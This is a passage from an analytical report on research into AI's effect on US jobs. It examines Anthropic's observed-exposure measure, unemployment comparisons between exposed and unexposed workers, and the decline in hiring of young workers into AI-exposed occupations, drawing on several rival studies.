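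The records also don't show what job the user has. When a shop owner asks Claude to build a website, the request counts towards the exposure of web developers, even if no web developer was involved. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its June report on Claude use that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs. In a survey in the same report, managers made up 23 percent of the Claude users who responded, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. The managers were evidently using Claude mostly for other occupations' tasks.

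Counting requests from people outside an occupation can help in studying job loss. A web developer can lose work because customers now build their own sites, and the measure would register that threat. But the same request might come from someone who would never have hired a developer, in which case no developer lost work. The August 2025 data also covered requests from around the world, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* notes, while the workers whose exposure they determine are American. A task can therefore count as covered because it is popular in India or Brazil.

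The feasibility ratings also date from 2023. Eloundou and her co-authors assumed a language model that could take in no more than 2,000 words and knew nothing about recent events. Models in late 2026 browse the web, operate software and work for hours on their own. A task that GPT-4 rated 0 can never count as covered, however much people now use Claude for it. The effect is small so far, because only 3 percent of the Claude use that Massenkoff and McCrory examined fell on tasks with a rating of 0. But the filter will exclude more as models take on work that seemed out of reach in 2023.

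Anthropic chose to give augmentation half weight rather than deriving the weight from data. The invented insurance clerk would score 0.30 if augmentation counted for nothing and 0.80 if it counted in full. Anthropic also chose to treat all API traffic as automation, which probably overstates automation. When it applied its five patterns to API requests from August 2025, only about 70 percent qualified. A task that appears only in API traffic gets a coverage of 1 under the formula, but would get 0.85 if 70 percent of its traffic counted as automation.

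Massenkoff and McCrory admit that they made judgment calls at every step, but they tried many alternatives and found that the ranking of jobs hardly changed. This is a good defense for McCrory's purposes, because he only needs to know which workers belong in the top quarter and which at zero. It gives less support for quoting 33 or 75 percent as a fact about the economy, since every score can change while the ranking stays the same. It also can't correct for a fault that all the alternatives share, such as their reliance on Claude data.

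Errors in the ranking would tend to hide harm. Suppose AI had raised unemployment by 2 percentage points among exposed workers, but a fifth of the people in the top quarter were there by mistake and unaffected. The measured rise would be only 1.6 points. If some workers with a score of zero were using other companies' AI and losing jobs because of it, the difference between the groups would shrink further.

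### Rival measures and later revisions

Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft built a similar measure in 2025 by matching conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's AI assistant, to the activities that make up each occupation. Like Anthropic's measure, it is limited to one company's users, but the users are different. A job that ranked high on both measures could therefore be classed as exposed with more confidence than one that ranked high on Claude data alone.

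Mouchel and colleagues tried to avoid relying on any one company's users. They had seven freely available AI models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET, assuming a 2026 AI system that could browse the web and use office software. The models also received news reports, research abstracts and details of working conditions. The researchers built one version of the index by averaging the ratings and another by weighting the models so that the result fitted Anthropic's data on Claude use.

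The fitted version moved some occupations a long way from their 2023 ratings. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for general pediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Despite three years of rapid progress in AI, the newer ratings did not raise exposure across the board. The average task score fell from 0.35 in 2023 to 0.31 in the simple average of the new ratings, but it was 0.47 when the models rated tasks without the news and other background material. The age of the 2023 ratings is therefore a problem, but it isn't clear whether it makes them too high or too low. The seven models were also fairly small, which may have made them underrate what the best systems can do.

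Exposure estimates depend most on how much credit they give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software. Using the 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues counted 5.5 million Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if such tasks got no credit, and 74.1 million if they got full credit. Anthropic's formula avoids part of this problem by requiring actual use. Tasks rated 0.5 and tasks rated 1 both pass its feasibility test, but they count only if usage records show that people have used AI for them.

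That requirement adds information because, among tasks rated feasible in 2023, the ratings are barely better than chance at predicting which ones people actually use Claude for. Across occupations, the 2023 ratings and observed exposure have a correlation of 0.64 (1 would be perfect agreement), and part of that correlation is built in because Anthropic uses the ratings as a filter. Mouchel and colleagues' simple average, which used no Claude data, did slightly better, at 0.66. The measures broadly agree on which jobs are exposed but can differ considerably on individual occupations.

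People may use Claude for a task even if it helps with only part of the work. Mouchel and colleagues' fitted index rates nearly a quarter of the tasks with observed coverage as having no exposure. Most of these tasks include some drafting or paperwork that Claude can help with, but most of the time is spent on other work. Anthropic's formula still applies at least half coverage to all the time such a task takes. Anthropic's January 2026 report tried a variant that also accounted for how often Claude succeeds at a task, but the March formula leaves that out.

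By June, Anthropic had begun sampling conversations continuously instead of relying on single weeks, as earlier reports had. People were increasingly using Claude for long tasks that it carried out largely on its own, and chat transcripts no longer captured everything they did with it. Anthropic still used observed exposure, and compared it with about 9,700 Claude users' estimates of how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own.

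Respondents' answers tended to be higher in occupations with higher observed exposure, which is some evidence that the measure ranks jobs sensibly. But the answers were consistently above observed exposure and below theoretical exposure. Anthropic took this to mean that people use AI for more than its measure captures, although the question was about what AI could do, not what respondents used it for. The respondents were also unusually keen users. About 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical jobs, which employ 4 percent of American workers, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June.

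## Testing for higher unemployment among exposed workers

Massenkoff and McCrory used an exposure score for each occupation to check whether unemployment had risen more among the workers most exposed to AI than among those with no exposure. In March 2026 they reported a slight relative rise since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but it was too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison is precise enough to rule out a large shock to exposed workers so far, but AI could still have put a few hundred thousand people out of work without the test detecting it.

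### How the comparison works

Interviewers for the CPS ask people with jobs what they do, and ask unemployed people what job they last had. Massenkoff and McCrory converted O*NET's occupation codes into the survey's codes with a table from *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. They could then assign each respondent the observed exposure of their current or last occupation. An unemployed programmer counts as highly exposed, and an unemployed cook as unexposed. They plotted unemployment since 2016 for the most exposed quarter of workers and for those with a score of zero.

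The level of unemployment in each group reveals little about AI, because office workers usually have lower unemployment than kitchen staff. What matters is whether the gap between the groups changes. Difference-in-differences measures this by taking the change in the exposed group's rate and subtracting the change in the unexposed group's rate. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Unemployment rate | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
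|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 2.8% | 3.5% | +0.7 points |
| Zero exposure | 6.0% | 6.5% | +0.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.2 points |

Difference-in-differences removes both the general slowdown and the permanent gap, and leaves 0.2 points that AI might explain.

The subtraction is correct only if both rates would have risen by the same number of points without AI. That is doubtful, because downturns usually hit manual and service workers harder. In the spring of 2020, unemployment rose by about 16 points in the least exposed quarter of occupations and about 5 points in the most exposed quarter, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, revised November 2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) also found that unemployment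 among less exposed workers is more sensitive to the business cycle.

Suppose that a slowdown normally raises unemployment half as much among exposed workers as among unexposed ones. In the example above, the exposed group's rate would then have risen by 0.25 points without AI, and AI could account for 0.45 points of the rise instead of 0.2. Unemployment could therefore rise equally in the two groups even if AI had put some exposed workers out of work.

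But the slowdown after 2022 was unusual. The technology sector began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT came out, and higher interest rates discouraged hiring. Both may have raised unemployment among programmers and other exposed workers independently of AI, in which case the comparison would exaggerate AI's effect. Dominski and colleagues tested their own version of the comparison on three-year periods that ended before ChatGPT's release, and found no difference between more and less exposed occupations. This result is reassuring about long-run trends but less informative about slowdowns, because those periods began before the pandemic and ended during the recovery.

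The pandemic can also bias the comparison. Unexposed workers had exceptionally high unemployment in 2020, so if the "before" period includes that year, their later recovery makes exposed workers look relatively worse off. This bias would exaggerate the harm from AI, so it can't explain why Massenkoff and McCrory found almost none.

### Why they chose unemployment, and what they found

Massenkoff and McCrory made unemployment their main outcome because they thought it captured economic harm most directly. An unemployed person wants a job and hasn't found one, whereas a fall in job advertisements for one role may not hurt anyone, since employers may be advertising more positions in a related role. They argued that the most harmful effects of AI should include a period of higher unemployment while displaced workers look for other work.

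Massenkoff and McCrory also had to decide how exposed workers must be before AI should affect them, which economists disagree about. In one model, employment might change only once AI can do some of every task in a job. Another study found that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but less so if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. Massenkoff and McCrory chose average exposure for simplicity, and assumed that AI would affect the most exposed workers first.

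During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers. Since then the two groups have followed similar paths. Unemployment among exposed workers has, on average, been slightly higher relative to unexposed workers since ChatGPT's release than before it, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Three further checks gave similar results. With cutoffs for "most exposed" ranging from the top half of workers to the top 5 percent, exposed workers did no worse than others and sometimes better. Narrowing the group should make a problem confined to a few occupations easier to see, because the top quarter would dilute it, although estimates for small groups are also less precise. Unemployment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was flat. Labor Department data on people claiming unemployment insurance, which don't depend on survey answers, showed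 no clear effect either.

In a brief July update, McCrory found that newer BLS data did not change the result. Neither The AI Daily Brief nor Lichtenberg reported the size of the new estimate or its margin of error. Lichtenberg described it as "no relative deterioration", which is a little stronger than the March result, a small rise that might or might not be real.

### How large an effect would show

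Massenkoff and McCrory estimated that the test could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. They based this on the confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, and called it a ballpark figure that would change as new data arrived.

They gave two examples of shocks that would be visible. In the first, employers lay off everyone in the top tenth of workers by exposure. A tenth of all workers is 40 percent of the top quarter, so unemployment in that quarter would jump from 3 to 43 percent. They calculated that the national rate would rise from 4 to 13 percent, though simple addition gives nearly 14. In the second, a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in the top quarter would double from 3 to 6 percent, as the national rate doubled after 2007.

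These examples are far above the detection limit. Converting the limit into a number of people shows what it means for the country. The United States had 6.9 million unemployed people in November 2026, a rate of 4.0 percent, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). That implies a labor force of about 172 million. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers adds 0.25 points to the national rate if nobody else is affected.

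| Rise in the most exposed quarter | Its new rate | Rise in the national rate | Extra unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point, the detection limit | 4% | 0.25 points | 430,000 |
| 3 points, the white-collar Great Recession | 6% | 0.75 points | 1.3 million |
| 23 points | 26% | 5.8 points | 10 million |

The last row shows how much unemployment would have to rise among the most exposed quarter of workers to lift the national rate from June's 4.2 percent to 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, if the whole rise fell on them. That increase is 23 times the detection limit, so it would be obvious. Even the white-collar Great Recession would have lifted the national rate only to about 5 percent, which people might have blamed on an ordinary slowdown. Comparing the groups would have revealed it, which is the main advantage of this test over the national figures.

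The test cannot distinguish an effect smaller than 1 percentage point from chance. If AI had put 400,000 office workers out of work, about 6 percent of all unemployed Americans, Massenkoff and McCrory could still have reported no significant rise. Whether that number is "material", as McCrory puts it, is partly a subjective judgment, since it would be small for the whole economy but serious for the people who lost their jobs.

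The main estimate would also respond slowly to a sudden change, because it averages over every month since ChatGPT's release. Suppose AI had no effect until June 2026, and overall unemployment then began to rise at the steady pace needed to reach 10 percent by May 2030. If the rise fell entirely on the most exposed quarter of workers, their unemployment rate would climb by about half a point a month. With each month counting equally, the average effect would take about 15 months to pass 1 point, and by then the exposed group's rate would be more than 7 points higher. An insignificant average effect is therefore weak evidence about the most recent months. Massenkoff and McCrory also plot the gap over time, and a careful reader would notice the change much sooner there.

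The detection limit also holds only if the exposure measure correctly identifies exposed workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, rebuilt a version of the measure from ten sets of records, covering Claude's consumer and business users and Microsoft's Copilot. Keeping everything else the same, they estimated how exposure related to employment after 2022. The largest estimate was 1.9 times the smallest, and switching from Claude's consumer records to its business records reversed the sign. Anthropic's measure may be less sensitive to the choice of records, because a task only has to pass a threshold, whereas their version gives more weight to tasks with more conversations. They also studied employment, not unemployment. But their results are a good reason to want tests that don't rely on Claude users.

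### What the comparison can miss

A rise in unemployment that affects everyone equally would not change the gap between exposed and unexposed workers. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge this but say they would not attribute such a rise to AI while AI leaves so many tasks unaffected. Their reply is reasonable for direct replacement, since a chatbot can't take a dishwasher's job, but less convincing for indirect effects. If laid-off office workers eat out less, restaurants need fewer dishwashers. Some of the office workers may also compete for restaurant jobs. Unemployment would then rise in both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would leave out part of the increase that AI had caused.

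The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can fall even when the economy loses jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the national rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026 even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs, because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 people. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year. If all of those people had been looking for work instead, the rate would have been almost 4.6 percent.

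Retirement and lower immigration may explain much of that decline, which would distort the comparison only if exposed workers left the labor force more often than unexposed ones. That is possible because exposed workers tend to be older and better paid, so more of them can afford to retire early. A financial analyst who takes a severance package at 61 and stops working, for example, never counts as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory recognize that young workers may leave the labor force, but they rely on their expectation that other displaced workers will look for new jobs. The high employment ratio among people aged 25 to 54 supports that expectation for their age group, but not for older workers.

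The test works less well for new entrants because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job. As Dominski and colleagues explain, someone who never got a customer service job can't raise the unemployment rate for customer service workers. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the data. Massenkoff and McCrory concede this, so they counted how often young workers start new jobs and found the evidence of weaker hiring that McCrory accepts.

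Ahn and Carollo find that about a tenth of unemployed people have no exposure score, because they either have no recorded occupation or report a military one. The national unemployment rate rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026. People without a score accounted for about 0.2 points of that, so a test based on past occupations leaves out more than a quarter of the rise.

Ahn and Carollo doubt that this biases their conclusions much. Unemployment rose by similar amounts among new entrants with and without work experience. When they gave the missing people the average scores of demographically similar people who had worked only briefly, the share in the low-exposure group went up. But this method relies on the jobs that similar people got. A graduate who wanted to become an analyst, and whose peers became waiters, would look unexposed even if AI was the reason no firm was hiring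 analysts.

The test also doesn't measure job quality. A programmer who loses his job and becomes a bartender is employed, so he doesn't count as harmed. If the bar later lets him go, he counts as an unemployed bartender and raises the rate in the unexposed group. Massenkoff and McCrory's argument that openings in one role can make up for losses in another holds only if the new job is about as good as the old one. Dominski and colleagues found that part-time work became less common in the occupations where exposure rose most, while it became more common overall. This suggests that employers did not generally respond to AI by cutting staff to part-time hours, but it doesn't show what happened to people who left those occupations.

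Survey error is the least worrying of these problems. A federal shutdown cancelled the October 2025 survey, and people may describe their last job vaguely. Random mistakes of this kind tend to hide harm, as errors in the exposure ranking do. Massenkoff and McCrory's check with unemployment insurance data helps because those records come from a different source, although they leave out people who don't qualify for benefits.

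### What other researchers found

The closest independent comparison is in SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, the Stanford brief that found unemployment rose slightly less among the most exposed fifth of workers than among the least exposed fifth. One of its three authors, Erika McEntarfer, ran the BLS until August 2025. The brief uses the CPS and extends EIG's earlier study with EIG's code. Its exposure scores come from an index published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which covers AI in general and doesn't depend on who uses Claude.

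The Stanford researchers' agreement with Massenkoff and McCrory is useful because the two groups measured exposure in very different ways. EIG had already tried five measures from four research papers and found consistent results. But when the economy slows, unemployment usually rises more among the least exposed workers than among the most exposed. After 2022 it rose by only 0.08 points more, a clearly smaller gap than that pattern would suggest. The Stanford figures are therefore good evidence against a large effect, but they don't rule out a small one.

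Dominski and colleagues had three language models rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages, from the systems that preceded ChatGPT to the AI agents of 2026. They checked whether unemployment rose more between early 2023 and mid-2026 in the occupations whose ratings had gone up most, after adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the gap between a typical office support job and a typical computer job, unemployment rose by 0.16 points more, but with a standard error of 0.12 the difference is not statistically significant.

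The most and least exposed quarters of occupations are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so the estimate implies a difference of about 0.4 points between them. The data are consistent with a difference of about −0.2 to 1.0 points. Dominski and colleagues use newer data and another measure of exposure but reach nearly the same conclusion as Massenkoff and McCrory. They find no clear effect but cannot rule out one of up to about a point.

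Their average combines different results for workers with and without a college degree. Among graduates, unemployment rose by 0.55 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure, with a standard error of 0.20, which is unlikely to be chance. Among workers without a degree, it did not rise. For graduates, a second method gave a similar but less certain estimate of 0.42 points. The survey records unemployed people under their last occupation, so the unemployed graduates in these estimates had lost or left exposed jobs.

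This fits awkwardly with McCrory's view that AI mostly helps skilled workers. But the number of graduates aged 30 to 49 working in the same occupations also rose. Dominski and colleagues think more graduates were both entering and leaving these jobs, and they don't claim that AI caused either change. AI could also help skilled workers on average while making some of them redundant.

Ahn and Carollo, whose paper appeared six days before McCrory's essay, offer the strongest evidence of a relative rise. They first sorted workers by the share of their tasks that a language model could speed up. In the top group, which includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry keyers, unemployment rose by 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and May 2026. It rose by 0.6 points in the next group and by 0.4 points in the two groups below. But the top group is only 4 percent of the labor force,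 so a one-point rise in its unemployment rate adds only about 70,000 unemployed people.

They then combined exposure with adoption, which they measured by how many job advertisements in a worker's industry mention AI skills. Workers with above-average scores on both make up 24 percent of the labor force, about the same share as Anthropic's most exposed quarter, though the two groups aren't identical. The unemployment rate in this group rose by slightly less than 1 percentage point, compared with 0.4 points among workers below average on both.

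The table below compares the estimates. Each figure is the rise in the more exposed group's unemployment minus the rise in the less exposed group's.

| Researchers | More exposed group | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|
| Massenkoff and McCrory | Top quarter of workers | Slightly above zero, not significant |
| SIEPR | Top fifth of workers | −0.08 points |
| Dominski and colleagues | Top quarter of occupations | About 0.4 points, not significant |
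| Ahn and Carollo | 24 percent with high exposure and adoption | Just under 0.6 points |
| Ahn and Carollo | 4 percent with the highest exposure | About 1 point |

The estimates for large groups conflict less than they seem to. A relative rise in unemployment of just under 0.6 percentage points among a quarter of the labor force is smaller than the 1 point that Massenkoff and McCrory could detect. It would add about 0.14 points to the national rate, or some 250,000 people. Unemployment among exposed workers could therefore have risen slightly, as Ahn and Carollo find, without contradicting McCrory's conclusion that nothing large has happened.

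The result for the smallest group is harder to reconcile, because Massenkoff and McCrory found no rise even in their top 5 percent. The two top groups contain different occupations, since one reflects what AI could do and the other what people use Claude for, and the comparison groups also differ. Ahn and Carollo's figure also depends on how they treat people with no recorded occupation. When they include all of them, the rise in the least exposed group goes from 0.4 to 0.9 points, which removes about half of the gap. The slump in the technology sector could explain part of the rest, because software developers are the largest occupation in the top group.

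Earlier studies also disagreed. According to Ahn and Carollo, EIG and the Budget Lab at Yale University found no relationship between exposure and unemployment in 2025, while economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found some evidence that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since 2022.

Ahn and Carollo also found that unemployment rose in their most exposed groups mainly because unemployed people took longer to find work. The rate at which workers lost their jobs changed by similar amounts in all groups. This fits the sequence that Amodei and the Axios reporters had described, in which employers cut hiring first, but cautious employers would also do that in an uncertain economy.

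Ahn and Carollo estimated AI's effect on the natural rate of unemployment, which excludes the effects of the business cycle. They think it has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since late 2022, or roughly 350,000 people, but stress that this is very uncertain. They also saw signs of recovery in the first half of 2026, when hiring of workers with high exposure and adoption began to pick up.

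## Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs

McCrory allowed one exception to his finding, a decline in the hiring of young people into the jobs most exposed to AI. Payroll records covering millions of Americans support him. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. AI probably explains part of the gap, but it isn't clear how much, because beginners in office work had other troubles in those years. Lichtenberg saw the exception as a weakness in McCrory's argument, since AI can enlarge the economy without protecting people trying to enter it.

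### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays flat

Suppose a firm employs 100 junior analysts, and 30 of them leave or are promoted each year. If it hires 20 replacements instead of 30, it will have 90 analysts after a year without dismissing anyone, and nobody will have claimed unemployment benefits. Some of the ten people who would have been hired stay at university, keep their current job, take a restaurant job, or stop looking. The rest keep searching and count as unemployed, but those who have never worked don't raise the unemployment rate for analysts.

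Weak hiring can still raise unemployment if it lasts long enough and other employers don't take people on. This happened in Canada. *The Weakest Link*, a study of the youth labor market there, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Layoffs stayed fairly low, and the study calls this a "last-in" rather than a "first-out" problem.

### Anthropic's own result

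Because CPS interviewers return to the same households in successive months, Massenkoff and McCrory could count how many people aged 22 to 25 reported a job they had not had a month earlier, and see whether those jobs were in exposed occupations. In Anthropic's March study, a steady 2 percent or so of young workers started a job with zero exposure each month. The monthly rate for the most exposed jobs began to fall behind in 2024 and ended up about half a percentage point lower. The average job-finding rate in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release was 14 percent lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no such drop.

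On 8 March 2026, three days after publication, Anthropic corrected reversed labels on its chart of these job starts. Anyone who relied on the original chart could have read the result backwards.

The 14 percent figure is only just statistically significant by the usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large almost one time in 20. Massenkoff and McCrory also examined several outcomes and age groups, which made a chance finding more likely. They add that survey answers about changing jobs are especially prone to error, and that the young people who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because a much larger dataset shows the same pattern.

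### The Stanford payroll studies

Those data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. In August 2025, three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), used ADP's records to show that employment had fallen among the youngest workers in exposed jobs, while older workers in the same occupations held steady or gained. They compared the young workers to the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of gas. They first estimated the relative decline at 13 percent, then raised the estimate to 16 percent in the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*.

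The current version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees under 70. Job titles are missing for about 30 percent of the sample, so the economists use the same worker's title from another month where they can. They sort occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI, using the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and her co-authors, so their main result doesn't depend on who uses Claude.

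Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent in the whole sample, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarizes the update. This agrees with McCrory's finding of no large change for exposed workers in general.

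Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

Nearly half of that gap is growth in less exposed jobs. If a graduate who would have become a junior accountant becomes a physiotherapist's assistant instead, she lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it in less exposed ones, so she is counted twice in the gap. The gap therefore overstates how many young people ended up without work. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9 percent, although it grew in every older group, by as much as 11 percent among workers aged 35 to 40.

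The three headline figures, 13, 16 and 19 percent, come from two different measures, so they don't form one series. The first two come from a model that compares young workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of firm-wide cutbacks. The third is the plain comparison above, which already showed a gap of 15 percent in July 2025, so that gap widened by 4 points in 11 months. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline, but they became more sensitive to technical choices when the economists improved their data processing, and are less certain than in 2025.

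The gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs opened because hiring fell further in exposed jobs, not because workers there lost their jobs more often. Fewer workers of every age have been leaving or losing jobs since 2022, and among the young, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of jobs as in the least exposed. However, one California study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates, which would be closer to what Amodei fears.

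### Where the decline is steepest

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records, which separate automation from augmentation, to test whether the type of AI use matters. Employment growth at ages 22 to 25 differed by about 10 percentage points between jobs one standard deviation apart in automated use, a typical difference between occupations. The gap was 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Jobs with more augmentation had slightly higher employment among workers over 40 but no clear difference among young workers. Newer Claude data gave similar results.

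The economists suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. New graduates have much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. Young people's employment did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant when the economists control for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The explanation is plausible, but these data aren't enough to distinguish it from a general problem with graduate jobs.

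Base pay changed much less than employment, but ADP's figure excludes bonuses and stock awards, so it could miss weaker total pay in finance or technology.

### How well the payroll figures represent the country

ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average American firm, and more of their employees work in exposed occupations. The sample includes very few small start-ups, which may be hiring some of the people that large firms no longer take. ADP also supports the Stanford laboratory financially, though it has the right to review the paper only for confidential information.

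Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their result against the American Community Survey, a household survey much larger than the CPS. The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of jobs between 2022 and 2024. A negative number means that employment grew more slowly in the most exposed fifth.

| Sector | ADP | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points |
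| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The survey's overall gap is small enough to be due to chance. In 2024, the Census Bureau revised how it weights answers to reflect new estimates of immigration, and this may explain some of the difference from ADP. Without weights, the survey's gap is 4.7 points, still far below ADP's.

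The two sources show similar results for offices but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Young people who would have gone into finance or consulting may have found exposed jobs in the public sector and health care instead, many of them with employers outside ADP's sample. The 19 percent gap is therefore a poor estimate of what has happened to young Americans as a whole, but it is better evidence about the white-collar employers Amodei had in mind. In a Census Bureau study based on government administrative records, Tucker finds a similar pattern by age and industry, which supports the direction of the result.

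Other research compares firms instead of occupations. AI World describes a study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum of 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. The study counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Junior hiring slowed sharply at these firms from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. ChatGPT had come out only a few months earlier, so few companies could have reorganized their work around it. Some may have hired fewer juniors in anticipation. Firms that seek AI specialists may also have had other reasons to want fewer juniors.

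### France and Canada

The French findings are closer to the US findings than the Canadian ones are. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. In June 2026 the French Treasury also reported an apparent slowdown in young people's employment. It added that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on jobs, and that firms sometimes blame AI when they cut staff for other reasons.

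According to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, a Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in Canada, because youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, an earlier study from the agency, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of a job's exposure. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* points to trade disputes and low consumer confidence as other reasons for Canadian firms to hire less, and reports that almost 90 percent of firms that adopted AI saw no change in employment.

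The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed jobs than in others, though the rates at which people leave or lose jobs have stayed similar in both groups. It measured the change from 2019, so part of it may predate ChatGPT. The Canadian evidence shows at least that youth hiring can slump without AI being a major cause, which makes it risky to assume that AI caused the whole American decline.

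### What the other explanations predict

Critics challenged the first Stanford study as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2026). Most accept that young people are struggling but dispute the cause, and the main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Timing | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Begins after late 2022 and grows as use spreads | Mainly beginners | Jobs where AI automates tasks |
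| Few hires and few layoffs | Lasts as long as hiring is weak | Mainly beginners | All jobs, especially those people enter after college |
| Higher interest rates | Begins in 2022 and fades after rates peak | Anyone looking for work | Industries that depend on borrowing |
| End of the pandemic boom | Stops once employment is back to normal | Recent hires of any age | Technology and other sectors that overexpanded |
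| Remote work | Begins in 2020 and persists | Mainly beginners | Jobs that people can do from home |

A labor market with few hires and few layoffs is bound to hurt beginners, and it might hurt those in exposed jobs most. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and employment at ages 22 to 25 depends heavily on that year's hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the younger sample is small and its figures vary a lot. They also calculate that firms cut hiring of exposed young workers below the level needed to replace those who leave, but did not do so for other groups. The general slump in hiring is a good explanation for why young workers do worse than older ones, but it explains less well why workers of the same age fare differently depending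 on their occupation.

Rising interest rates don't explain the gap well. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, but the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. The jobs most vulnerable to rate increases, such as construction, also tend to have little exposure to AI. Adjusting for occupations' sensitivity to rates leaves the estimated gap almost unchanged. The Stanford economists acknowledge that this adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods, and may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

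The pandemic boom explains more of the decline. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell back to roughly where it had started by November 2022. The end of the boom doesn't explain why relative employment in exposed jobs fell about 17 more points by June 2026.

The speed of the decline gives less support to the AI explanation. Exposed jobs lost 13 points in the roughly 28 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 points in the 43 months after it, so they were falling behind slightly faster before the release. The unwinding of the boom is an obvious cause of the earlier fall, and the later fall needs a different explanation. Still, the trend alone shows no clear break in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

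Overhiring at technology companies can't account for the later fall either. The estimate barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms. These results also count against another explanation some people give for the slump in hiring programmers, a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from deducting software development costs immediately.

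Some blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring, arguing that beginners learn from the people around them and are harder to train in an empty office. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports on research finding that working from home weakens the incentive to hire young people. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring shrinks considerably once they account for remote work. In ADP's data, it hardly shrinks. The Stanford economists followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect that the results differ because the data do. Their strongest reply is that young people's employment also grew more slowly in jobs that are highly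 exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk.

### The difficulty with education

The only adjustment that makes a large difference to the Stanford result is the one for the share of an occupation's workers who have a college degree. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after each adjustment. The first column uses firms that ADP has covered since 2018, and the second uses a larger group covered since 2021.

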